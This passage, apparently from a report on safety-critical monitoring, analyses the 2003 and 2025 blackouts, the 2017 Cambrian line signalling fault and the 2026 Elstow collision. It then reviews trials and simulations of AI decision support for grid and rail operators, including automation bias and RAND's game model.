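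An independent display would have shown which lines were lost, though not that the alarms had failed. Many control rooms had a map board, a large wall diagram of the main lines and power stations, but FirstEnergy's did not. A board with its own connection to the grid could have shown the Harding–Chamberlin line out of service at 15:05, although someone would still have had to notice. Most of the pen charts were on separate equipment but took their data from the failed servers, so they were not independent. A few had direct connections and kept working, but they mostly showed the grid's frequency, which revealed little about individual lines.

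Loss-of-monitoring procedures set out what operators should do once they know they can no longer rely on their screens. Operators might check the main lines by hand every few minutes, send staff to substations and ask neighbouring companies to watch more closely. *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), a report by NERC, the industry body that then wrote the grid's voluntary operating rules, found that no specific procedure required FirstEnergy to warn MISO if it lost a critical function in its control centre.

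Such a procedure cannot help operators who are unaware of the failure, but FirstEnergy's computer staff knew at 14:41 that the first server had failed. Instructing them to telephone the control room at once would have cost almost nothing and given the operators a warning 24 minutes before Harding–Chamberlin tripped. No operator clearly recognised the failure until 15:42. According to the trade magazine Electric Energy Online, the control centre had lost its mains supply a minute earlier, and the lights had flickered as it switched to backup power.

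The heartbeat would have given the earliest warning, but it would have been little use without a procedure for what to do next. Together, the two would have made AEP's calls much harder to dismiss.

### The Iberian blackout of 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. Digital Substation, a trade publication, puts the lost demand at 25,638 MW in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal, together about half the 2003 figure. ENTSO-E, the European association of grid operators, convened 49 experts to investigate. Its *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) describes the blackout as the first of its kind because it resulted from excessive voltage.

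Voltage depends heavily on reactive power, which moves back and forth between the grid and electrical equipment without doing useful work. Too much of it raises the voltage, and lightly loaded lines add to the excess because they produce more reactive power than they absorb. Generators can absorb some of it. When the voltage climbs, operators can also connect shunt reactors, which are large coils that absorb reactive power.

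The Spanish operators had warning signs from about 10:30, when the first significant voltage variations began. The grid later went through episodes of oscillation, in which power and voltage swung up and down. Operators damped the oscillations, but their measures also raised the voltage, though it stayed within the permitted range. When the voltage was low during the swings, they had disconnected some shunt reactors, which are devices that lower voltage. By 12:32, only about 58 per cent of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected, and operators had to switch in the rest manually.

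Then the voltage rose too fast for manual switching. At 12:32:57, 355 MW of generation disconnected in Granada. Another 727 MW followed in Badajoz at 12:33:16, and 928 MW across several provinces a second later. Many of these generators had been absorbing reactive power, so each loss pushed the voltage higher and caused more generators to disconnect. By 12:33:21, 24 seconds after the Granada loss, the lines to France and Morocco had opened. That is less than half the time the American alarm standard allows an operator for a single alarm.

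Automatic defences acted within those seconds, but they were designed for a shortage of generation, so they cut off customers. This does not reduce excess voltage, and may add to it by leaving the lines more lightly loaded.

The operators also had incomplete information. Many small solar installations, including those on houses, disconnected as the voltage rose, and the investigators could only estimate how much generation this removed. Digital Substation's *How a 90-Second Cascade Blacked Out the Iberian Peninsula* lists poor visibility of such generators among the root causes. Modern Power Systems reports that even after the event, the panel had serious difficulty getting good data from several Spanish distribution and generating companies.

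ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) therefore recommends better monitoring, but alarms for the generators that disconnected would have come too late to help. Operators would have needed an earlier warning that the margin was shrinking while every voltage was still within limits. Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its 400-kilovolt grid, compared with 420 in Portugal, so there was little room between Spain's limit and the voltage at which generators began to disconnect. With an hour's notice, operators might have connected more shunt reactors or asked power stations to absorb more reactive power.

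Spain's operators would also have needed equipment that responded to voltage. Some conventional power stations absorbed less reactive power than the rules required, and many wind and solar plants kept their reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. Political argument after the blackout centred on Spain's dependence on renewable energy (Maturana and Blackburn, 2026), but the panel found no single cause. The operators in Ohio had about an hour between the first lost line and the cascade, but their alarms were not working. In Spain, automatic voltage control had to make the fastest responses, because no operator can use an alarm that arrives a few seconds before a blackout.

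## The Cambrian line: speed restrictions shown to signallers but not sent to trains

On the morning of 20 October 2017, four trains ran along the Welsh coast without the temporary speed limits that protected people at seven level crossings. The signallers' screen showed all the limits as in force. Nobody was hurt. The software was conventional, with no trained model. The main account is *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), by the Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), which investigates accidents on British railways but does not assign blame.

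### How a speed limit reaches the driver

On most British lines, drivers read signals and signs beside the track. The Cambrian lines, which run from Shrewsbury to Aberystwyth and Pwllheli, have had in-cab signalling since 2011, as a British pilot of a European system. A computer called the radio block centre, at the Machynlleth control centre, sends each train a "movement authority" by radio, which is permission to travel along a particular stretch of track and includes the maximum speed. A screen in the cab marks that speed on the rim of a speedometer, and equipment on the train enforces it.

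The radio block centre stores permanent speed limits in memory that survives a restart. Temporary limits come from a separate system called GEST. A signaller types the limit into the GEST terminal the two signallers share, and GEST sends it to the radio block centre. The radio block centre reports back which limits it holds, and GEST compares them with what the signaller typed. The terminal then shows a green flag for each limit that matches and a red flag for each that does not.

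This line has no trackside signs for temporary speed limits. Drivers must still read about the limits in weekly operating notices and report any that do not appear on the cab screen. On the morning of the incident, signallers and drivers had four sources of information about the limits, one of which differed from the other three.

| Who used it | Source | Where its information came from | Temporary limits |
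|---|---|---|---|
| Signallers | GEST terminal | GEST's data from before a restart | Seven |
| Signallers | Printed list beside the terminal | The limits staff had imposed | Seven |
| Drivers | Cab screen | The radio block centre | None |
| Drivers | Weekly operating notices | The limits staff had imposed | Seven |

### The restart and the driver who noticed

Just after 23:00 on 19 October, equipment on a train at Machynlleth requested part of a movement authority that it had already given up to another train. The radio block centre restarted itself. Its programmers had designed it to do this in conflicts of this kind, because a controlled restart is safer than continuing in a situation they had not foreseen. Such restarts happened 10 to 12 times a year.

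The restart erased the temporary speed limits from the radio block centre's memory. GEST should have sent them again but did not, and its terminal kept showing the old list with green flags. Signallers were instructed to compare the flags with the printed list and, if they matched, click a button to let trains run. GEST should have disabled the button if the radio block centre's limits were wrong, but the button still worked. Normal running resumed at about 23:19.

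After a normal restart, the flags turn red, disappear and come back green one at a time, but with this fault they all come back green at once. This was the one visible clue, but the signallers did not have to watch the flags return, and RAIB found no evidence that they noticed anything unusual. An "unknown exception" message probably also appeared briefly on a screen in the equipment room, where nobody normally worked.

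The next morning, the first three drivers reported nothing wrong. At about 10:02, the fourth train travelled at about 80 km/h (50 mph) through a 30 km/h (19 mph) limit between Barmouth and Llanaber. The limit had been there since 2014 to give people at a level crossing enough time to see a train coming. If they can see 200 metres along the track, for example, they have 24 seconds before a train at 30 km/h reaches them, but only 9 seconds at 80 km/h.

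After passing through, the driver told the signaller that the permitted speed on his screen did not reflect temporary limits, according to RAIB's *Loss of speed restrictions on the Cambrian line, 20 October 2017* (2018). A technician then discovered that no train was receiving the limits. Restarting the computers did not help. The supplier's engineer then had the technician delete GEST's stored data, and staff re-entered all seven limits. A test train received them in its cab, and normal service resumed at 15:50.

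The driver could notice the fault because he had the weekly notices, which had not passed through GEST. But the three drivers before him had the same notices, and none reported the missing limits, though some may have slowed down from memory. RAIB suggests that staff rely so heavily on the cab screen that it may override what they remember from the notices, a form of automation bias.

### One program behind two safeguards

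One part of the GEST program exchanged data with the radio block centre and another with the signallers' terminal. A third part between them, called the Operation thread, sent the speed restrictions to the radio block centre and any changes to the terminal. Laboratory tests showed that if the Operation thread stopped, the rest of the system would look as it had on the night of the restart.

The Operation thread most likely stopped because a database was corrupted. GEST stored every limit twice, once in kilometres along the line and once as a distance from a radio beacon on the track, and matched the two by an identity code. If one copy was labelled TSR01 and the other had become TSR07, the thread would have found no match and stopped. This could have happened days before the restart without anyone knowing, because trains would have kept receiving the limits already in the radio block centre's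 memory.

The two outer parts of GEST checked their connections every half second and would have raised an alarm if either had failed. Both connections were working, but nothing monitored the Operation thread. FirstEnergy's start-up checks had similarly missed the frozen alarms in 2003. The GEST terminal also received only changes to the list, so it could not distinguish a stopped program from an unchanged list.

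This was a common-cause failure, because the Operation thread handled both sending the speed limits and showing signallers whether the limits had arrived. European standards grade safety functions from level 1 to level 4. Speed limits on this line had to meet level 4, which means roughly no more than one dangerous failure in a billion hours, or 114,000 years. The supplier, Ansaldo STS (now part of Hitachi), built GEST only to level 2 and relied on the signallers' check to reach level 4.

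As an invented example, suppose GEST restarted 11 times a year and failed to reload the limits after one restart in 1,000, and signallers with an independent display missed one failure in 100. Trains would then run without the limits about once in 9,000 years. If the display depended on the same failed program, signallers would miss every failure, and this would happen about once in 91 years. Even with an independent display, the design seems optimistic, because a person comparing two lists that almost always match is unlikely to make up a shortfall of two safety levels.

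### How the weakness got through design and approval

The written requirements specified that the terminal must always show the limits the radio block centre was actually using, but not that this information must travel by a different route from the limits themselves. Engineers in France wrote the software specification and a team in Spain wrote the program. RAIB thinks the Spanish team probably did not know that the two routes had to be separate.

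Engineers considered in the hazard analysis, which lists what could go wrong and how to prevent it, that GEST might fail to apply or display the correct limits. They therefore required the display to always be consistent with the radio block centre. However, nobody identified the Operation thread as a single point of failure, and the test meant to confirm the requirement did not include stopping the thread. Ansaldo STS could not produce any documented analysis of what would happen if it stopped. Such analysis on paper matters a great deal because it is impossible to test every combination of events in this kind of software.

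Ansaldo STS had adapted GEST from a Spanish high-speed line for use in Wales and on a new French line. Approval in Wales relied heavily on the French project, which supplied much of the safety case although its design was unfinished. On the French line, track maintenance staff would have the GEST terminals, so signallers would have had to ask them to check the limits after every restart. To avoid this inconvenience, engineers changed the French radio block centre so that it kept temporary limits through a restart. The change also removed the danger, although that was not its purpose. Ansaldo STS could have made the same change in Wales but considered it unnecessary because the signallers checked the display.

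Lloyd's Register Rail, the independent safety assessor, nearly found the gap. It asked for evidence of a full independent assessment of the French version of GEST, and classed the request in its most serious category. Ansaldo STS replied that GEST had no safety case of its own because the French railway company SNCF had not required one, and supplied SNCF's comments on the whole signalling system. The assessor accepted these and closed the query before the French line went into service, so it did not learn of later changes to the design.

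Network Rail, which owns the line, had countersigned a report stating that the French version met its safety requirements. In RAIB's view, Network Rail should have recognised the shortcomings in the documents but probably lacked the experience to do so. It had set up expert review groups and hired contractors who knew the technology, but it had asked neither the groups nor the assessor to examine GEST's requirements critically.

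### Why checks on the signalling logic missed a data fault

The radio block centre correctly processed the data it had. It had no temporary speed limits in memory, so it sent out movement authorities without any. A test of its logic would have passed, much as QRISK2's formula calculated correctly from wrong data. An empty list is also valid, because a railway has no temporary limits on some days. To detect the problem, the radio block centre would have needed more information, such as a message from a separate program that it should be holding seven limits.

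The most demanding checks also concentrated on the most important equipment. European approval covered the radio block centre and the radio beacons on the track, but not GEST, the program that supplied data about the railway. The body that assessed the system against the European rules therefore did not have to examine in detail how GEST worked, even though the technical requirements said this data must meet a quality matching level 4.

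Permanent speed limits were better protected because engineers had loaded and checked them once, before the in-cab signalling came fully into use in 2011, whereas temporary limits needed checking again after every restart. Staff had introduced the temporary limits on the Cambrian line between 2014 and 2016, and Network Rail kept them beyond the six months the industry standard normally allows while it worked on plans to close or upgrade the crossings. If it had made the limits permanent, the restart would not have erased them.

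### Lost records and later repairs

The cause remains partly uncertain because staff deleted the best evidence while restoring service. They saved one log but not GEST's own event log or its database, because nobody had told them which data to keep. Hitachi's engineers had to build a replica in France and work out how GEST operated from its software, partly because few of the original design records could be found. They could reproduce the failure by corrupting the database, but could not prove that corruption had caused the failure in Wales.

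Soon after the incident, the control centre began requiring staff to enter all temporary limits by hand after a restart and verify them with a test train. Later instructions replaced this with a second restart and an independent check of the data log, plus a daily check that trains were receiving the limits. These are better safeguards than the green flags because they use information from outside the GEST terminal. RAIB also asked Hitachi for a technical solution that would not depend on people. The rail regulator's letter to RAIB, *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (Stewart, 2024), lists that recommendation as closed.

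Drivers can also miss temporary limits for reasons other than a fault in the in-cab signalling. *Overspeeds in blanket speed restrictions, south Wales, 27 January 2025* (2025) describes incidents in which trains exceeded limits covering a wide area, and calls for more reliable ways of telling drivers and signallers about such limits. On the Cambrian lines, RAIB has opened a preliminary examination of another in-cab signalling failure, near Welshpool on 15 September 2026. It classes this as a "wrong side" failure, meaning one that leaves the railway less safe. Nothing published so far connects it with the 2017 fault.

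### The collision at Elstow

At about 17:13 on 19 June 2026, a train from Corby to London ran into the back of a stationary train from Nottingham near Elstow, south of Bedford. The collision killed the driver of the Corby train and injured more than 160 of the estimated 257 people on the two trains. RAIB's account is provisional because the report it published on 1 October is an interim one.

According to Black Cat Radio's *RAIB issues interim report into the train crash near Elstow*, the front train had stopped unexpectedly after its emergency brake came on automatically. Camera footage from the Corby train confirms that the signal protecting the stationary train was red. The Corby train passed the signal at about 58 mph while accelerating. Its driver first braked about ten seconds before the collision, at about 76 mph, and the train hit the front train at around 50 mph.

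If the train slowed at a steady rate, it covered about 280 metres in those ten seconds and would have needed about 500 metres to stop. On this rough estimate, braking about six seconds earlier would have avoided the collision. Braking three seconds earlier would have reduced the impact speed to about 36 mph and the energy of the crash by nearly half.

It is less clear what warnings the driver received. Britain's automatic warning system uses magnets between the rails to sound a horn in the cab when a train approaches a yellow or red signal. The driver must then press a button, or the brakes come on. The horn is the same for both colours, so a driver can acknowledge it correctly and still misjudge the signal. It is not known whether anything like this happened at Elstow.

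Hutchinson (2026), in *Bedford train crash report highlights technical faults and missed warnings*, says the October report revealed missed warnings and unrecognised alarms. In Mondaq's *RAIB Interim Report Identifies Early Factors In Bedford Rail Crash* (2026), a lawyer acting for an injured passenger interprets the report as suggesting that the automatic warning system may have had a problem and that human error was likely a factor. RAIB is still investigating why the train passed the red signal, and the police and the rail regulator have their own investigations. In late October, RAIB's home page featured no newer publication about Elstow.

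A collision in Spain in October 2026 is another reason to wait before blaming one person. Sur in English's *Spain train crash first official report* (2026) reports that at least 69 people died when a high-speed train hit another that had stopped because of a safety-system fault. The transport minister had blamed a single human error, but the investigators' first report, also preliminary, points to a series of faults and decisions. In both countries, a protective system left a train standing on a main line, and its safety then depended on the protection behind it.

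### What AI monitoring could have caught

Railway companies use AI to monitor equipment, obstacles and drivers, and other tools help signallers reschedule traffic after a delay. Equipment models look for early signs of wear. For example, the motor that moves a set of points (the movable rails that send a train onto another track) may draw slightly more current each week as the mechanism stiffens, and a model can flag this before the points jam. Obstacle detection systems use cameras, radar or lasers, on the train or at a level crossing, to find people, vehicles and other objects on the track. Driver-alertness systems track the driver's eyes and head, and sound an alarm or vibrate the seat if they seem drowsy or distracted.

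An evaluation of any of these tools needs at least a miss rate (the share of real problems the tool fails to detect) and a false-alarm rate (how often it gives a warning when nothing is wrong). A false-alarm rate that looks low can still cause trouble because real problems are rare. Suppose an alertness monitor misses only 10 per cent of dangerous lapses and gives one false alarm every 20 hours, and a driver has one such lapse in 2,000 hours. In that time, the driver will get 100 false alarms and, on average, 0.9 real ones. After months of this, the driver may well start to ignore the alarm.

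An alertness monitor would not have helped on the Cambrian line, because a fully alert driver could still follow a wrong speed on the cab screen. Obstacle detection might have detected a person on a crossing, though perhaps too late for a train at 80 km/h, and it would not have revealed the missing limits. An equipment model would have found no fault in GEST's connections, but it might have detected that some of the usual entries were missing if it had read GEST's internal log. However, at 10 to 12 restarts a year, it would have had only about 70 examples to learn from since the in-cab signalling came fully into use.

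A much simpler program, without AI, could have caught the fault by reading the limits directly from the radio block centre, counting them and comparing the total with the signallers' list. The centre had none and the list had seven, so the program would have found the mismatch in a fraction of a second, before the first train moved.

Elstow is a better case for AI, although open questions about the cause limit the conclusions. If the reported fault on the front train developed gradually, a model monitoring the equipment might have found it in time to prevent the unexpected stop. An alertness monitor could have helped if the Corby driver was drowsy or looking away, which RAIB has not established, but not if he was attentive and misread the signal or an alert in the cab.

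Obstacle detection would have worked whatever the reason for passing the signal, provided it could recognise the stationary train from about 500 metres away. The Corby train approached on a right-hand curve, which may have blocked the view. Detection at 400 metres would still have reduced the impact speed considerably if the system had braked the train itself or the driver had responded at once.

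In-cab signalling like the Cambrian line's is a more direct remedy, because it supervises the train's speed and is designed to brake before the train reaches the end of its movement authority. It does not need a camera or a view around the curve. But it cannot prevent every collision. RAIB's *Collision between two passenger trains near Talerddig* (2026) records that two trains collided on the Cambrian lines in October 2024.

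Automatic braking also makes false alarms more serious. If an obstacle detector wrongly stopped a train once every 10,000 kilometres, a fleet covering ten million kilometres a year would make 1,000 unnecessary emergency stops. Each would leave a train standing where the driver behind did not expect one, as happened at Elstow.

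## AI advice in grid and rail control rooms: trials and a simulation

Grid and railway companies are starting to test AI tools that advise operators, for example on how to relieve an overloaded line or which of two delayed trains should go first. Much of the European research is part of AI4REALNET, a project that runs from October 2023 to March 2027 on a budget of about €4 million, according to *AINETUS* (Bessa, 2026), a presentation by the project's coordinator. The partners include the grid companies RTE in France and TenneT in the Netherlands and Germany, the Swiss and German railways, and Portugal's air traffic organisation.

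### What the AI proposes and what the operator decides

On the grid, the task is to manage congestion, which occurs when a line carries more than its limit or would do so if another line were lost. Operators can switch connections to reroute power, change the output of power stations, use batteries or limit consumption. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues explain in *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures* that operators now mostly work out their options from experience and check them in a simulator. The AI assistant would search the options and recommend some, and the operator would choose.

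Each choice has a "last time to decide", which is the deadline minus the time the action needs. If a line will disconnect at 15:00 and a power station needs 20 minutes to change its output, the operator must decide by 14:40, and even good advice is useless if it arrives later.

When a train is late or a track is blocked, railway dispatchers reschedule traffic by changing trains' speeds, routes or platforms, sometimes within minutes. On a busy network, holding one train can delay others much later and far away. An AI tool could propose a new plan for the dispatcher to check, or check a plan the dispatcher proposes. In a more automated version, it would carry out its own plans, and supervisors would only adjust its priorities, such as how much a freight train's delay matters.

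CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, the European Union's summary of the project, describes three levels: full human control, "co-learning" (people and AI learn from each other), and full AI control. Tools already in use are closer to full human control. Germany's rail infrastructure company is rolling out an AI assistant for dispatchers and wants a fully digital decision process by 2027, according to Railway Gazette's *DB InfraGO embraces artificial intelligence to support train dispatchers*.

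### How the test environments work

Researchers cannot let an untested program switch real power lines, so AI4REALNET uses simulators: Grid2Op for the grid, Flatland for railways and BlueSky for air traffic. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes a version of Grid2Op in its account of a competition that predates the project. The simulated grid is a third of a standard test network and advances in five-minute steps. At each step, the AI program receives the flow on every line and chooses from more than 70,000 switching actions, as well as changes in power station output. A line that stays overloaded for about 15 minutes disconnects. About once a day, a second program, the "opponent", disconnects a line for two to eight hours. The run ends in failure as soon as any customer loses power.

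The simulated AI program always receives the true state of the grid. In Ohio in 2003, frozen alarms hid the loss of lines, and the coordinator's model listed a disconnected line as working. A program could score perfectly in this version of Grid2Op without being tested on either problem. AI4REALNET has since added programs that simulate cyberattacks and failures. Its test plan has 12 scenarios and 62 performance measures, including some for operators' trust and workload.

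Ließner, Renold and colleagues (2026), in *Governed negotiation for human-centric disruption-aware railway dispatching in flatland*, used the Flatland railway simulation to test a method in which trains reserve short stretches of track. The method settles conflicting claims with fixed rules and uses no trained model. Trains never blocked one another with reservations, but did in all five scenarios in a comparison version. But the comparison version was a stress test and did not represent an experienced dispatcher. The simulation also had no real signalling or timetable constraints and no human users.

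### GridOptions and its eight users

AI4REALNET's most direct evidence from working operators concerns GridOptions, a tool in TenneT's control room. It uses forecasts up to 24 hours ahead and offers several plans for avoiding congestion. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues) explains that the operator sees evidence for and against each plan instead of one recommendation to accept or reject. This is meant to prevent both blind acceptance and needless distrust. The tool does no switching itself. The operator checks which lines would be overloaded, compares the plans, looks up the exact switching actions and gives the instructions by telephone.

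*User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of the tool with all eight senior operators who use it. Each worked through 11 small tasks in the control room. Nobody failed, four needed no help, and the average score was 90 out of 100. Trust in AI tools was more moderate, at 69. The tool scored 92 for usability and zero for workload, but these figures come from only three operators, two of whom the researchers had picked because they had done very well on the tasks. Two of the five researchers worked for TenneT.

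The test shows that the operators can use GridOptions, but not whether they make better decisions with it, because nobody did the same work without it. Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge that the test also included no poor plans. The operators sometimes skipped the last step, opening the substation drawing, because they already knew the switching actions. Skipping it saves time when the plan is right, but an operator could miss an unexpected action in a wrong plan.

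Adding one bad plan to the test would not have been enough. If operators accept 10 per cent of bad plans on average, the chance that all eight would reject theirs is 0.9⁸, or 43 per cent, so the test could easily have missed the problem.

GridOptions gives advice, but an operator cannot ask it to try again with a different constraint. In *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026) propose a two-way version after watching operators at work. In an emergency, the operator would limit the search to one area so that the AI could produce a single plan in under five minutes. With several hours left, the operator would weigh costs against risks, fix some choices and ask for more plans. A day ahead, when forecasts disagree, the operator and the AI would look for plans that work in several kinds of weather. Operators have not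 yet tested this design.

American work has also focused on the tool rather than its users. Argonne National Laboratory built GridMind, an assistant based on large language models that takes its numbers from established grid software. Researchers tested its accuracy, speed and reliability on standard grid models and reported consistently correct results. Those tests provide little evidence of what a busy operator would do with an incorrect result.

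### An assistant that warns before it fails

An operator could rely on an imperfect assistant more safely if it warned them whenever it was likely to fail. Marot and colleagues tested this idea in a competition that attracted 100 participants. Each entry had to run the simulated grid and, when it had low confidence in its own actions, send an alarm naming one of three areas.

To be useful, an alarm had to come between 10 and 60 minutes before the failure. A later alarm would leave the operator no time to study the problem, and an earlier one would be too vague. The ideal was 35 minutes, which earned 100 points if the alarm identified the right area. A failure without a useful warning brought a 200-point penalty.

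The rules also discouraged constant alarms by treating the operator's attention as a budget. Each alarm used one unit, and the budget held at most three units and recovered at 1.5 units a day. After three alarms in quick succession, the assistant had to wait about 16 hours before sending another.

The two best entries each kept the grid running in 16 of 24 simulated weeks. The winner gave a useful warning before five of its eight failures, and the runner-up before four of eight. They were much worse at predicting where the trouble would be. A well-timed alarm for the wrong area still earned two-thirds of the points. The published scores suggest that only one of the nine useful warnings named the right area, when guessing would have got about three right.

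The winner sent an average of 0.63 alarms a day, which is very few by control room standards. But at that rate it would have sent about 70 alarms in the 16 weeks it handled without help, compared with five useful warnings before failures, so an operator might start ignoring its alarms.

The attention budget also had a drawback. In one run, the runner-up sent its last alarm 75 minutes before the failure, which was too early to count, and had no budget left for another. A real operator can still listen to a fourth alarm in one afternoon, so a limit like this is better as a scoring rule than as a feature of a working tool.

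The researchers then tried simple alarm rules, such as sending an alarm when one line was out and another was overloaded. This rule gave a useful warning in 14 of 24 runs with an assistant that took no action, but in only 10 with a more capable one. Adding a calculation of what would happen if another line failed raised these figures to 21 and 13. The capable assistant solved the easy problems, so its remaining failures were harder to predict. This is a problem for the approach, because a more capable assistant requires a better alarm, and its operators will have had less practice at taking over.

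No operators took part in the competition, so it did not test whether 35 minutes is enough for someone to take over. AI4REALNET is continuing this line of work and releasing software that includes a function to predict when the AI will fail.

### People with AI, people alone and AI alone

Studies of grid and rail operators are too few to show whether AI advice improves decisions, so the best evidence comes from other kinds of work. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI outperformed people alone by an average Hedges' g of 0.53, which means the difference between the two averages was about half the typical spread of the results. For example, if operators' times for clearing an overload had a standard deviation of four minutes, 0.53 would mean finishing about two minutes sooner.

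However, people with AI did worse, by 0.35, than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. This figure comes from only 171 results, because most experiments didn't test the AI by itself. An earlier study by the same researchers, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), covered mostly older kinds of AI and found the same pattern. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than the better of the two by 0.23.

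The 2024 results also depended on whether people or the AI were better at the task. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that the combination of the two beat people alone by 0.46 when people were better, and trailed the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. For example, if an AI tool chooses the right plan 95 per cent of the time and an operator 80 per cent, an operator who sometimes overrules correct advice might end up at 90 per cent, which is better than working alone but worse than the tool.

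Having a person approve each decision can lower average performance, so a grid company needs evidence that the approval catches serious errors. This is not a reason to remove the operator, because the averages come mostly from ordinary tasks, and the operator's main value may lie in rare cases that are new to the AI.

The 2026 figures should also be treated with caution because AI programs did the searching, reading and data extraction. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage and had a different AI model check more. The experiments varied greatly, and the analysis excluded simple predictive models and rule-based aids, so it provides little evidence about tools such as GridOptions. The 2024 study is probably closer to control rooms in this respect, although it covers older AI.

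*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in a still closer setting. The 92 participants, mostly chemical engineering students, handled faults in a simulated formaldehyde plant, including one with an alarm flood. One group had basic displays, a second had the same displays with fewer unimportant alarms, a third also had on-screen procedures, and a fourth also had AI advice. The third and fourth groups differed only in the AI, so the comparison between them is fair. But with 23 people in each group, the experiment had less than an even chance of detecting an improvement of 0.53. It did not test the AI working alone.

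### Automation bias, explanations and loss of practice

Automation bias is easiest to measure when researchers deliberately give wrong advice. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, radiologists read breast scans with suggestions they believed came from an AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports that their accuracy fell from about 80 per cent to between 20 and 45 per cent when the suggestions were wrong. Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it.

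The joint model of AI and crew error described earlier used an invented figure of 60 per cent for *a*, the chance that a crew fails to correct a wrong tool. If crews behave like radiologists, *a* could be between 55 and 80 per cent, so that figure was not especially pessimistic. Grid operators may differ from radiologists, though, because they can often test a plan in a simulator before using it, which radiologists cannot do with a diagnosis.

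Better tools may make people less careful. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* also describes a 2022 experiment in which recruiters with a high-quality AI read CVs less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one.

A trial of control room advice should therefore include wrong advice, but it is hard to decide how much. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) describes a medical experiment in which three of the 12 recommendations each participant received were wrong. This gives researchers plenty of errors to study, but it may also make participants suspicious. A good grid tool might be wrong one time in a hundred, and its users would have had months to get used to accepting its advice. An experiment with many errors could easily underestimate their automation bias.

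Explanations seem to help people on average. Vaccaro and colleagues (2026) found larger gains over people working alone when the AI explained its advice (p = 0.002), but reported no such link when the comparison was with the better of person or AI. Dividing the work between person and AI was associated with better results on both measures. These findings are exploratory, since experiments with explanations may have differed from the others in many ways. An explanation also cannot correct bad data. If a tool recommends a plan because a broken sensor shows an occupied line as empty, the explanation "this line is empty" accurately gives the tool's reason but is wrong about the line.

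Loss of practice, one of Bainbridge's main worries, is harder to study because it takes months. Vaccaro and colleagues say their estimates do not establish how working with AI affects learning or the retention of skills. The GridOptions test did not study this either. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) is about how experiments should measure effects that change as people keep using an algorithm. In a control room, a fairly direct method would be to have operators handle the same kinds of fault without the tool, once before it is introduced and again six months later. Comparing them with a group that never had the tool would show how much their skills would have changed anyway.

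### RAND's simulation of AI on a shared grid

All of these experiments look at people using one tool. *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues, 2025), a study from the American research organisation RAND, simulates a grid on which more and more companies use AI. The simulation is a mathematical model with no real grid or human operators.

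The game has two types of player. Generators choose how much power to produce, and load aggregators, which supply groups of customers, choose how much to take. Generators want low costs and aggregators want the benefit of using power, but all of them pay a penalty when total supply and demand do not match. The researchers measured how well the whole grid did with a welfare score:

welfare = benefit to users − cost of generation − λ × |demand + losses − supply|

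The vertical bars mean that the size of the mismatch counts, not its direction, and λ is a number large enough that mismatches make the score much worse. The scores were negative, so those closer to zero were better.

In each round, the program picks one player at random to choose a new action, while the others keep theirs. Random communication failures prevent some players from changing anything. A player usually picks the best action available but occasionally picks a worse one. The chance of picking an action with payoff *u* is

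exp(T·u) / (sum of exp(T·u) over all available actions)

where a higher T makes the player choose the best action more reliably. If one action is worth 0 and another −2, a player with T = 1 picks the worse one 12 per cent of the time. With T = 3, this falls to 0.25 per cent.

The researchers tested four possible advantages of AI, one at a time. An AI player could act more often, lose communication half as often, have a higher T, or consider every possible action while others considered only small changes. For each advantage, they varied the number of AI players and ran the game 50 times for 1,000 rounds. Only the wider choice of actions caused trouble.

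| AI players of each type | What happened with the wider choice of actions |
|---|---|
| 1 | Welfare rose very slowly, to about −15,000 |
| 3 | Welfare rose faster, to about −16,000, and stayed fairly stable |
| 6, 10 or 12 | Welfare rose fastest, but more and more runs then fell towards about −4.5 million |

The paper describes the stable case as three AI players of each type in one place and as six in another, so the point at which the system becomes unstable is uncertain even within the model.

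### Why performance fell

The AI players did worse because they could make larger mistakes. Suppose a generator is producing the right amount of power, 100 megawatts (MW). Without AI, its next output can only be 99, 100 or 101 MW, so a mistake is at most 1 MW and the next player can easily correct it. With AI, its next output can be anything from 0 to 200 MW, and one unlucky choice can leave the grid 80 MW short.

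A longer list of options can also make mistakes more frequent. If every wrong choice were 8 points worse than the right one and T were 1, the player with three options would choose wrongly about once in 1,500 turns, and the player with 201 options about once in 16. This example exaggerates the effect, because in RAND's model larger mismatches carry larger penalties, which makes them less likely.

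After a large mistake, the next player often could not correct it. That player might be the wrong type, be limited to small changes, or make another mistake. Meanwhile, other players adjusted to the new situation. In the researchers' version of the original game, runs that reached the low score never recovered, probably because no player could improve the outcome by changing only its own action. When only a few players were AIs, large mistakes were rarer, and the cautious majority kept the grid steady.

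Restricting the AI players to small changes as well made the runs stable, but the results, at about −970,000, were far worse than the best ones. Tapia and colleagues think a wider but still limited range might work better.

The RAND researchers limit the result to cases where the AI's actions are unrestricted, a large share of players use it, and poor decisions are at least possible. They also warn that the result applies to one algorithm and one set of assumptions. The working paper has not been formally peer reviewed, and the researchers could not exactly reproduce the 2020 study they built on. Both studies found a stable outcome at a similarly low score, but RAND's runs could also reach scores near zero, which the earlier study had not found. RAND's model does not include overloaded lines or cascading failures, so a score of −4.5 million does not represent a blackout.

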